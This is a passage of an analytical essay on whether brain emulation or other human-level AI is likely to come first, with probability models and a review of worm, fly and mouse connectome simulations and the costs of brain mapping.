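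Salamon gave one of the main reasons for using emulations to create safe AI in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. If a project were four years ahead of its rivals and could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, its emulated researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design a safe AI before anyone caught up. But they could also design dangerous AI faster.

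Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. All the technologies emulation needs would also speed up brain-like AI. Computational neuroscience seemed the most likely bottleneck, and Salamon thought more funding could help there. But it is also the field most likely to uncover learning rules that AI designers could use. Salamon concluded only that speeding up emulation was "at least worth investigating".

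The best guess of participants in the 2011 workshop was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. They had given every route the same 14% chance of a good outcome, so they based their judgment on timing. Work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and most participants presumably wanted more time to prepare. The workshop report acknowledged many shortcomings in how these opinions were collected.

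The equal percentages may also hide an important difference in safety between emulation and brain-inspired AI. If the chance of a good outcome were 30% with emulation first and 5% with brain-inspired AI first, a push for emulation with a 36% chance of success would give a 14% chance of a good outcome overall. With a 60% chance of success, the overall figure would rise to 20%, and with a 20% chance it would fall to 10%. Someone who believes that emulation is much safer could therefore still oppose funding it if the programme would probably produce brain-inspired AI first.

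The critic who thought neuroscience had not progressed far enough objects mainly that partial knowledge of the brain could produce AI first. The critic argues that solving nearly every problem of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. The percentages are illustrative. The critic's reasoning is that a project able to copy a whole brain could copy part of one much earlier, and that AI companies are better placed than anyone to exploit the parts. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, already employs neuroscientists who hope to discover the brain's core algorithm.

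A single secret project might keep its partial results to itself, but it would need many people for many years, and the critic doubts it could avoid leaks. The project could also try to leave out the most dangerous knowledge by copying only the brain's fast electrical signals and ignoring the slow chemistry of learning. The resulting copy might seem human for half a minute, but it couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts, and the critic thinks it would be about as useful as a present-day language model.

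Byrnes agrees that brain-inspired AI would probably come first but still wants researchers to map a human connectome. Byrnes expects to find the learning methods most useful to AI in the cortex. Biologists have already published a vast amount about its structure, so more wiring diagrams should add little there but much more in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of small specialised circuits. Byrnes thinks these circuits produce human social drives such as compassion, and wants people to understand them before anyone builds a brain-like AI without them.

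A finished connectome might also let emulation follow soon after brain-inspired AI instead of many decades later. Byrnes thinks that with great secrecy and some luck, one project might even have emulations to itself for a while. But Byrnes expects any period with emulations and no other brain-like AI to last a couple of years at most, because people who had reverse-engineered a brain could also alter it. They could make the cortex ten times larger, or replace every human drive with a desire to raise a company's share price.

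The critic of emulation research is somewhat sympathetic to mapping the brain's connections, as long as the mappers don't try to work out its learning algorithm. But if the mappers publish their maps, they can't stop other people from trying.

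## How steps and leaps affect which technology arrives first

Even if brain research speeds up AI, emulation could still come first if AI is slow enough. Knowing whether each technology advances in steps or leaps doesn't settle which will arrive first, because the order also depends on how long each takes. Two people can agree that AI advances in small steps and that emulation would arrive in a leap, yet disagree about the order because one expects the steps to take three centuries and the other ten years.

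### The four combinations

Each route could advance in steps or in a leap, which gives four combinations. The placements in the table are approximate, because the people who have argued about these combinations hold more qualified views than it can show.

| AI | Emulation | Whose view comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Steps | Tomasik |
| Steps | Leap | Hanson, Grace, Christiano |
| Leap | Steps | Bostrom |
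| Leap | Leap | Yudkowsky |

Tomasik expected AI to improve gradually and thought ordinary AI techniques might fill the gaps in a crude emulation. The first emulations might then be only slightly more useful than the AI of the time.

Hanson, Grace and Christiano also expected AI to advance mostly in steps, but they thought copying a brain could produce a large jump. Hanson expected emulation to come first, while Christiano thought that was somewhat unlikely because of spillover.

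Bostrom described the two routes in almost the opposite way. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, his book held that incremental progress could produce the technologies for emulation by very roughly mid-century. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". He also expected an intermediate stage, a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind. By contrast, he thought researchers working on brain-inspired AI might need only a few more basic principles before somebody could put a system together.

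Emulation may have an advantage because its developers need not wait for a new idea, but Bostrom wrote that nobody knows which path will reach human-level machine intelligence first. He also wrote that work on emulation would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude emulation.

In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace doubted Bostrom's view that a transition to emulations would be slower than a transition to AI, because copying is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress. They disagree less if Bostrom was describing the work toward emulation and Grace was describing the result, since steady work can produce a sudden result.

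Yudkowsky expected AI to leap, and found it believable that someone could copy a brain without understanding it. Grace thought it strange that people so often expected leaps in both AI and brain emulation, for entirely different reasons, and asked whether this was a coincidence. If each leap had a 30% chance and the reasons were unrelated, the chance of both would be only 9%. One participant suggested that the leaps had a common cause, because both technologies let intelligence run outside the biological brain, faster and in more places. Grace replied that this benefit comes only once an emulation works, so it can't explain a sudden advance up to that point.

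*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model the risks of advanced AI, includes a table in which Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump in capabilities around human level, while Christiano and Hanson do not. The table should be read with some care, because the project's researchers compiled it from their own understanding of what each had said in public. It doesn't show that Christiano considered emulation particularly likely to cause a big jump. Hanson's view is hard to record as a yes or no because the first emulations might cost more than the workers they could replace, so machine capabilities might jump years before the economy does.

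### Slow steps and fast steps

Hanson's case for emulation rested on how slowly AI was advancing. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that researchers in the parts of AI he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in about twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Over the next few years he asked specialists in other areas the same question. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language and Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had already been better than people twenty years earlier.

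If AI moves 5–10% of the way to human level every twenty years, the remaining 90–95% would take 180 to 380 years. Hanson told Horgan that the technologies for emulation would probably be ready within roughly a century, so on these figures emulation would arrive at least 80 years before AI. He later wrote that emulations would come first even if they took many centuries, which assumes that AI would take even longer.

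If AI moved four times as fast, it would cover the same distance in 45 to 95 years and would probably come first, even if its steps were just as small. A technology that needs a thousand small insights will take 200 years if researchers find five a year, but ten years if they find a hundred a year. So even if Hanson is right that AI progress consists of many small improvements, he could be wrong about which technology arrives first.

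The estimates of AI's speed were weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that Hanson informally surveyed about fifteen experts. It also warns that a few subfields may reach human level long before the rest, and that some important subfields may not exist yet. Linear extrapolation from the answers Hanson collected gave 372 years to human-level AI, but the same method gave only 36 years when applied to a larger survey from 2016. In the larger survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating, compared with 44% of those who answered that question for Hanson.

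Extrapolating in a straight line is also a problem. A reply based on interviews with Shulman pointed out that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown about a thousandfold in the twenty years the experts were describing. If similar growth continued for another 372 years, researchers would have around 10⁵³ times as much computing power. That is far more than the reply's estimate of what evolution needed to produce human intelligence, so it would be very odd if AI needed that much.

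More plausibly, the experts' percentages rise faster near the end. A dollar that grows by 10% a year takes 217 years to become $1 billion, but only 24 more to become $10 billion. Someone who saw it reach $1 billion, a tenth of the $10 billion target, and extended a straight line would expect to wait almost two thousand more years. Evolution may have followed a similar pattern. When chimpanzees appeared, more than 99% of the time between the first animals and people had passed, but few researchers would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 99% of the way to human level.

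AI has since advanced much faster than Hanson's estimate implied. But AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that in 2024 he still expected emulations before other kinds of cheap human-level AI, although researchers generally expect the opposite. He was less definite in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where he expected AI of some kind to transform the economy, perhaps as emulations but perhaps in "more alien forms".

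Even if Hanson is right that emulation comes first, its lead could be short. He imagined that engineered AI needed another three centuries at the present rate of economic growth. Since the economy doubles about every fifteen years, that is twenty doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through and made the economy double every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. Hanson argued that those months would feel like at least a thousand years to emulations that think much faster than people.

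### A simple model of the race

A simple model can separate the effect of the pattern of progress (steps or leaps) from the effect of its speed. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Each technology either arrives on a predictable date, T years from now, or depends on a breakthrough that has the same chance of coming each year. Let a be that yearly chance for AI and e the yearly chance for emulation. If e is 1/40, emulation has about a 2.5% chance each year and an average wait of 40 years.

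Suppose first that AI advances steadily and will reach human level in T years, while emulation waits for a breakthrough. The chance that emulation comes first is

1 − exp(−eT)

The term exp(−eT) is the chance that the breakthrough doesn't happen before AI arrives. With e = 1/40, emulation comes first 63% of the time if AI is 40 years away, 39% if it is 20 years away and 12% if it is five years away. Emulation's chance of coming first falls as AI gets closer, even if nothing changes in emulation research.

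Emulation arrives first 63% of the time even when its average wait equals AI's, because a few very long waits raise the average. At this rate, half of all breakthroughs would come within 28 years.

If both technologies wait for breakthroughs, the chance that emulation comes first is

e/(e + a)

If emulation's chance e is 1/40 and AI's chance a is 1/10, AI is four times as likely to arrive first, so emulation arrives first 20% of the time. If spillover from brain research doubles AI's chance to 1/5, AI becomes eight times as likely to arrive first, and emulation's share falls to 11%.

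Suppose more funding for neuroscience doubled both chances. Emulation would still arrive first 20% of the time, but the average wait for whichever came first would fall from eight years to four. Research that raises both chances by the same proportion makes the first arrival sooner without changing the odds of which technology it will be. Anyone who wants emulation to come first would need research that raises its chance by a larger proportion than AI's.

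The formula can also turn two median forecasts into rough odds. Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and AISafety.info gives Anders Sandberg's median for emulation as 2064. From 2014, those dates were 36 and 50 years away. If each technology had a constant yearly chance of arriving that fitted its median, emulation would come first about 42% of the time. By late 2026, some forecasters gave human-level AI about a 50% chance of arriving within two years. If the median for emulation were still 2064, emulation would have only about a 5% chance of coming first. Both calculations assume the same pattern of progress, but the second assumes much faster progress in AI.

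Now suppose that emulation is the predictable technology and AI is waiting for a breakthrough. Emulation comes first only if AI's breakthrough stays away for the whole T years, which has a chance of

exp(−aT)

If AI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each year and emulation is a steady engineering project that will finish on schedule in 40 years, emulation comes first only about 2% of the time. If AI's yearly chance were one in a hundred, emulation would come first 67% of the time.

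If both dates are predictable, the technology with the earlier date arrives first. In practice, both forecasts would have errors. Suppose the best guesses are 2040 for AI and 2055 for emulation, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of ten years each. Emulation would then come first about 14% of the time.

The next table compares all four combinations using two pairs of average times. In the third column, AI takes 10 years on average and emulation takes 40. The last column swaps those averages.

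| AI | Emulation | Emulation first, if AI averages 10 years and emulation 40 | Emulation first, if AI averages 40 years and emulation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable date | Predictable date | 0% | 100% |
| Predictable date | Breakthrough | 22% | 98% |
| Breakthrough | Predictable date | 2% | 78% |
| Breakthrough | Breakthrough | 20% | 80% |

In every row, swapping the two technologies' speeds changes which one is likely to arrive first. Changing the pattern of steps or leaps shifts the chances by up to 22 percentage points, but never enough to change the likely winner. An unpredictable breakthrough mostly helps the slower technology, which otherwise could not get ahead by luck.

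### One breakthrough or several

AI may need several breakthroughs, one after another. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four: language or common sense, learning that builds on earlier learning, discovering how to organise actions at several levels, and managing one's own thinking. If AI needs k breakthroughs in sequence and each has a yearly chance r, the chance that emulation comes first is

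1 − (r/(r + e))ᵏ

At each stage, r/(r + e) is the chance that AI makes its next breakthrough before emulation arrives. AI has to succeed at every stage to arrive first, so its overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose each of Russell's four breakthroughs takes ten years on average. With e = 1/40, AI has an 80% chance of getting through each stage before emulation arrives, but only a 41% chance of getting through all four, so emulation comes first 59% of the time. If each breakthrough instead takes two and a half years on average, for a total of ten, emulation comes first about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for a single ten-year breakthrough. Adding more ten-year steps therefore makes emulation much more likely to come first, while splitting the same ten years into more steps hardly changes the odds.

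The project's researchers planned to sort the remaining work into three sizes. "Few" meant no more than two new paradigms, such as deep learning, and fewer than ten smaller breakthroughs, such as the transformer. "Intermediate" meant three to nine paradigms and 10–100 smaller breakthroughs, and "huge" meant more than that. They said they had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough, so any count is uncertain.

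### Where the simple model goes wrong

Human-level AI and brain emulation are not independent, because both rely on shared inputs such as computing power. A shortage that slows both in proportion would not change the odds of which arrives first. For example, if more expensive chips doubled the time to human-level AI and halved emulation's yearly chance, the product of the two, eT, would stay the same. But if emulation already has enough computing power and still needs better scanners, a chip shortage might delay only AI. Delaying AI from 20 years to 40 would raise emulation's chance of arriving first from 39% to 63%.

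Constant yearly chances are also unrealistic. Nobody can emulate a human brain next year, because emulation can't arrive until the slowest of its three technologies is ready. Suppose emulation has no chance for 15 years and a yearly chance of 1/40 after that. If AI is 20 years away, emulation has only five years in which it could arrive first, and its chance of doing so falls from 39% to 12%. If AI is five years away, emulation has no chance of arriving first. Replacing eT in the formula with the sum of the yearly chances up to AI's arrival allows for changes like this.

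AI's yearly chance of success may also be rising or falling. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, which should raise the chance, but a long run of failures is evidence that the remaining problem is hard. A 2021 estimate based on other ambitious scientific projects put the chance of success in a given year at 1/(Y + m), where Y is the number of years people have already tried and m depends on how long such projects usually take. Counting from 1956, with m at 44, the chance for 2022 was 1/110, or 0.9%, and it would fall slightly with each unsuccessful year. The formula ignores how good AI systems have become, so it gives far too low a chance for 2026.

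The model may also put a technology in the wrong row, because the date of a leap in capability can be predictable, as it was for the first transatlantic missile. Hanson thinks emulation would be a leap too, but that people could estimate its date from trends in computers, scanners and models of brain cells. His forecast therefore belongs in the row where both dates are predictable and the technology with the earlier date arrives first.

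AI could have the opposite problem, improving steadily with no clear finishing line. If Ord is right that there may be one more layer of ability to master or ten, people can't use smooth progress to predict when AI will reach human level. Predicting which technology arrives first depends on how well people can date each arrival, rather than on the size of the final jump.

### A more detailed model

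The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project published a fuller model in 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It covers seven routes to "high-level machine intelligence", roughly the same as human-level machine intelligence. The routes include present-day deep learning with ordinary improvements, simulated evolution, brain-inspired AI, emulation, and a catch-all for methods nobody has thought of yet. Each route succeeds once its hardware and software are both ready. The researchers planned to run the model many times with different random assumptions and see how often each route came first.

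This design deals with some of the simple model's faults. All the routes draw on the same projection of computing power, so a run with slow progress in chips can delay several of them together. The projection, however, leaves out specialised chips that might help one route more than another. It also leaves out feedback, such as weaker AI speeding up economic growth and so increasing the money available for stronger AI.

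Emulation has more requirements than most of the other routes. It needs scanners, neuroscience and hardware, and its developers also have to overcome legal and social barriers, because many people find the idea of copying a brain disturbing. The model includes a delay between the scanners and the neuroscience, because researchers have to use the scanners in slow laboratory experiments before they know how to interpret a scan.

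The project's model makes spillover depend on whether people can make large changes to a brain's design without ruining it, rather than simply doubling AI's chances. If they can, the neuroscience needed for brain-inspired AI comes before the neuroscience needed for emulation, but by no more than the delay between scanners and neuroscience. If almost any large change makes a brain work worse, brain-inspired AI gets no such head start, because it would have to be nearly a complete copy of a brain to work at all.

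The researchers pointed out two biases in their method. A forecast for whichever route comes first tends to be too early, because the route forecast to come first is often the one whose date they have underestimated most. A forecast for a route that needs several things tends to be too late, because the requirement forecast to come last is often the one whose date they have overestimated most. If errors are independent and bell-shaped with a standard deviation of ten years, the earlier of two equally distant routes would look about six years too early on average, and the latest of three equally distant requirements would look about eight years too late. Engineered AI has several possible routes and emulation needs several technologies, so both biases could make AI look further ahead of emulation than it is. AI's routes also have several requirements, which partly offsets this.

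The project's researchers also reverse the usual order of the argument, which uses the pattern of progress to predict which technology arrives first. They start by estimating which route wins and what held it up, then ask how large the final jump would be. They give emulation as a likely case of "missing gears", in which the last step makes everything else work. For AI, they treat an early arrival as a sign that few breakthroughs remain, in which case the last one could be a large part of the whole problem. But there may be no breakthroughs left to make. If present methods need only more computing power, AI could arrive both early and gradually.

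## What worm, fly and mouse models show about copying a brain

How soon emulation could arrive depends partly on what it requires besides a map of the brain. Small animals provide the best test so far. Scientists have complete wiring maps, called connectomes, for a worm and a fly, and a single graphics chip can run a simple model of either. Yet nobody has emulated either animal, which suggests that a wiring map and a computer are not enough.

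### Forty years with the worm's map

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers at MRC LMB in Cambridge published a map of their connections, or connectome, in 1986, according to the laboratory's announcement *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, counted about ten complete worm connectomes, covering both sexes and five stages of development.

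Models based on these maps can do a few of the things that worms do. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of simulated nervous systems in simulated bodies, describes a 2024 model that reproduced the zigzag path worms take towards something attractive. But Schons argues that an emulation must have an accurate wiring diagram, realistic activity in its neurons, the effects of hormones and some non-neuronal cells, and connections that change with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

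The worm's map doesn't even reliably predict how activity spreads from one neuron to another. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) cite worm recordings that show this, and attribute the mismatch to chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, like those between the oxytocin neurons in Byrnes's example.

The worm models are strong evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough to copy a brain. They are weaker evidence that people have to understand a brain before they can copy it, because the modellers may mainly lack measurements, such as the strength of each connection. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, so they also have little data to check a model against. The effort has also been small, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly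 on brain emulation.

### Turning a fly's wiring into a working model

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. The map covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Муха на экране*, a Russian overview of fly simulations in Троицкий вариант.

Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to build a model of 127,400 neurons. Each one follows two equations:

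T dv/dt = g − (v − V)

τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving from other neurons. The constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. After 1.8 milliseconds, the input g of every neuron it connects to changes by

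± 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses

The sign is plus if the first neuron excites others and minus if it inhibits them. Under these equations, a single spike makes a resting neuron fire only if the spike arrives through about 160 synapses. Connections in recent fly maps average three to five synapses, so a neuron usually fires only when many inputs arrive at nearly the same time.

The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. Software predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The other values were the same for every neuron and came from earlier research, except for the figure of 0.275 millivolts, which the researchers chose.

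The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run at a moderate level of stimulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

The researchers then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But since only 14 types had the effect, someone who predicted "no" every time would have scored 87%. The 10 correct "yes" predictions out of 11 are better evidence that the model works.

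Another result is more impressive because biologists didn't expect it. They had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e might attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the fly tasted very strong sugar, and live flies behaved that way. Altogether, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct, or 84% without the test of 106 types.

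Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting one usually has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitor. It also missed one that seems to depend on neuropeptides, slower chemical messengers that the model leaves out.

These results support the idea of copying a brain without understanding it, since the researchers didn't specify what the model's circuits were for. But the results cover only feeding and antennal grooming. Biologists already knew which neurons detect sugar and which move the feeding tube, so the researchers knew which neurons to activate in the model and which to check for a response. The 91% measures how well those predictions did, not how much of a fly has been copied.

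### Eon Systems' simulated fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is now head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, wrote that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" (ISPR, *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix*, 2026).

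Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes how the engineers combined Shiu's brain model with an existing model of fly vision and a simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

| Part of the simulated fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and synapse counts | The fly connectome |
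| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Software predictions |
| Neuron thresholds and timing | Published values, the same for every neuron |
| Vision | A separate model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Links from brain to body | A few neurons, with effects that engineers chose by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

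Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals. The brain model can send signals to turn or speed up, but the trained controllers move the fly's legs. The video therefore doesn't show that the connectome contains working instructions for walking. Eon wrote that its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic walking can be misleading. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body, feeding signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the simulated fly walked much like a real one.

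Brunton and colleagues said a random network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they didn't test this, and a reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network might have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. Even so, the experiment shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for a brain model when engineers have trained the link to the legs. Shiu partly agreed with the critics, saying Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

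### The flies that played video games

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a larger connectome in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Because the nerve cord controls the legs and wings, modellers could now follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons.

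Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. In one demonstration, each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and a program translates the resulting activity into game controls. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that when the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. The developer, Alex Wormuth, said the simulated fly had killed an enemy but probably hadn't learned that it needed to, according to Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026).

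Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how several of these demonstrations worked. Beat Saber is a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. The fly that played it had trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted its connections until the fly did what they wanted. Mineault concluded that in such projects "the connectome is beside the point".

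Some researchers openly train their models. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller with the same structure as the fly's connectome and trained it to move a simulated body by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. This may be a useful way to build controllers, but it is closer to brain-inspired AI than to emulation. Training can make up for whatever the connectome lacks, so a successful result doesn't show how much the connectome contributed.

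### What the wiring does without training

A fairer test leaves the model untrained. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord and kept all the values from Shiu's model. They set criteria for success in advance, then tested 15 pathways with known functions, of which seven passed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input.

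One of the failures involved the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between this neuron and the motor neurons for jumping, too few to make them fire. In live flies an electrical junction helps carry the signal, but the map doesn't record electrical junctions. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand.

They also put the model in a simulated body and let it search for 32 sources of odour, of which it reached 95%. When they kept each neuron's number of connections but changed its partners, it reached only 18%. This looked like strong evidence that the fly's own wiring was guiding the model.

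In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and found another explanation. The original researchers had written a rule that slows the legs on the side with more odour, which turns the fly towards the source. The brain model supplied only one number, which set how strongly the rule applied.

| Version of the rebuilt fly | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 |
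| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 |
| Real wiring, steering rule off | 1.9 |
| Random walk | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, brain's number fixed | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, brain's number fixed | 22.9 |
| Smell-learning area disabled, brain's number fixed | 24.8 |

With the steering rule off, a fly with the real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the brain's number fixed, a shuffled or damaged brain did about as well as an intact one. So the wiring affected whether the fly approached the smell, but the programmers' steering rule determined how it got there. The rebuilt fly reached 71% of the sources, compared with 95% in the original, so the reproduction was not exact.

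Muñoz Arias also tested what the female and male maps could do by themselves. Sugar made both models extend their feeding tubes, and pushing a leg joint triggered a reflex that resisted the push. The reflex still worked in 39 of 40 tests in which motors or different artificial muscles moved the legs. The leg circuits produced a rhythm, but only after he replaced the spiking neurons with a smoother model.

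Neither the male nor the female fly model could stand, coordinate its six legs or fly steadily without an added controller. An approaching object triggered a take-off signal in the male model but never in the female model, whose map lacks labels for much of the left visual system. Modellers who rely on a single map may therefore mistake gaps in the data for facts about flies.

The fly results partly support both sides of the argument. The fly's wiring produced reflexes and commands that nobody had designed, as advocates of copying predict. It didn't produce coordinated walking or flight, and Muñoz Arias couldn't tell whether the cause was the missing chemistry, the use of synapse counts as connection strengths, or an inaccurate simulated body.

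### Learning and the strength of connections

Two connections with the same number of synapses can have very different effects, so a synapse count is only a rough guide to a connection's strength. Mineault adds that a connectome leaves out the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. The models use averages for these missing details, and most of the models cannot learn.

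Minnick and colleagues did add one kind of learning. They paired a smell with a dopamine signal that weakened certain synapses, and their simulated fly began to turn away from a smell it had approached before. But they had to correct the model before it could distinguish smells. Any smell activated about 68% of the cells that are supposed to identify it, compared with 5–10% in real flies. They fixed this by reducing one class of connection to 15% of its original strength.

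That repair required knowing how a healthy fly's brain responds to smells. With a less familiar circuit, the researchers might not have noticed the fault or known which connection to change. This supports Byrnes's argument that people need to understand a brain well enough to find the mistakes in a copy. It doesn't show that they need a full theory of how the brain works, because a recording of normal activity might be enough to reveal the mistakes.

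Such recordings are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail, and that very few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal. They propose collecting both from worms, flies and young zebrafish, then learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. Januszewski and Jain's team has released a first version of such a dataset for one zebrafish. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates that fly and zebrafish emulations could be three to eight years away.

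A rule that works in flies might not work in mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little from one fly to the next, and that their wiring determines much of what they do. More depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. A model that treats every synapse as equally strong might therefore lose more of a mouse's abilities than a fly's.

### The falling price of a mouse map

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest detailed map covers roughly 120,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The Allen Institute says researchers have modelled 230,000 neurons from the same region, out of about 70 million in the whole brain.

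Computing power is not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple mouse model would need about 0.1 petaflops, or a hundred trillion calculations a second, which one modern graphics chip can supply. It would also need one to two terabytes of memory, the combined memory of four to seven such chips. A model with finer chemical detail would need far more.

The map has been the more expensive part. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate, $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for checking, allowed up to 17 years. By 2026 Schons thought the map could cost about $100 million and take five years, or 70 to 210 times less money. He credits three advances:

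- Expansion microscopy uses a swelling gel to enlarge brain tissue, now by up to twenty times. Researchers can then image it with light instead of electron microscopes.
- Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of proteins. Coloured antibodies make the combinations visible, so software can recognise pieces of the same cell.
- PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, traces neurons with far fewer errors, so people have less to correct.

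Most of the saving has to come from reducing the work of checking the map. People spent 33 person-years correcting the FlyWire map and 44 correcting the male fly map, about half an hour per neuron in both cases. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 17,500 person-years. It would probably take longer, because mouse neurons are larger and more complicated.

Google's earlier tracing software started from one pixel in an image and worked outwards to find the other pixels in the same cell. PATHFINDER is more accurate, partly because its developers added artificial neurons to its training data. Schons says it can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, so a five-year project would need about 170 copies running day and night.

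Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that better software had already made checking about as cheap as imaging. Adding that checking cost to the Wellcome imaging estimate gives a total of $400–600 million. Reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging. Expansion microscopy could provide that, but nobody has used it to trace a complete mouse brain, and protein barcoding is still at an early stage. Schons worked on both the 2025 report and the later estimate, so the two are not independent.

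Expansion microscopy could reduce costs, and unlike electron microscopy, it can also show which proteins are present at a synapse. If those proteins indicate how strong the synapse is, the same scan could provide the wiring and some of the missing strengths.

So far, AI has probably helped brain mapping more than the reverse. Faster progress in AI could therefore bring emulation forward, even if it brings human-level AI forward by more.

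### Whether cheaper maps are a leap

AI Impacts' method can give a rough estimate of how far ahead of the trend a mouse map would be. Zanichelli and colleagues put the inflation-adjusted cost of mapping one neuron at $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 for recent zebrafish. That cost halved about every 5.3 years between 1986 and 2025. A $100 million mouse map would cost about $1.43 per neuron. At the earlier rate, reaching that price would take another 32 years, so such a map finished in 2031 would be about 26 years ahead of the trend.

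The size of the largest map gives a similar result. The largest map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 166,700 in 2026, doubling about every 4.4 years. At that pace a mouse map would be 38 years away, so finishing one in five years would be 33 years ahead of the trend. Either result would count as a substantial discontinuity, but not a large one. But each trend relies on only two dates and compares different animals.

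The leap also hasn't happened yet. The sharp drop between 2023 and 2026 was in the estimated price, and several separate technical improvements contributed to it. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years. On Schons's schedule, nobody would have a complete map to copy until about three years after that deadline.

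A cheap map of the mouse brain would be a leap in scanning but not necessarily in emulation, since worm researchers have had a complete map for forty years without achieving a full emulation. If zebrafish researchers found a way to work out a synapse's strength from an image, and the method also worked in mammals, a mouse emulation could follow quickly. Otherwise, researchers would have to study how the mouse's brain learns before they could run the copy.

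## When emulation could follow human-level AI

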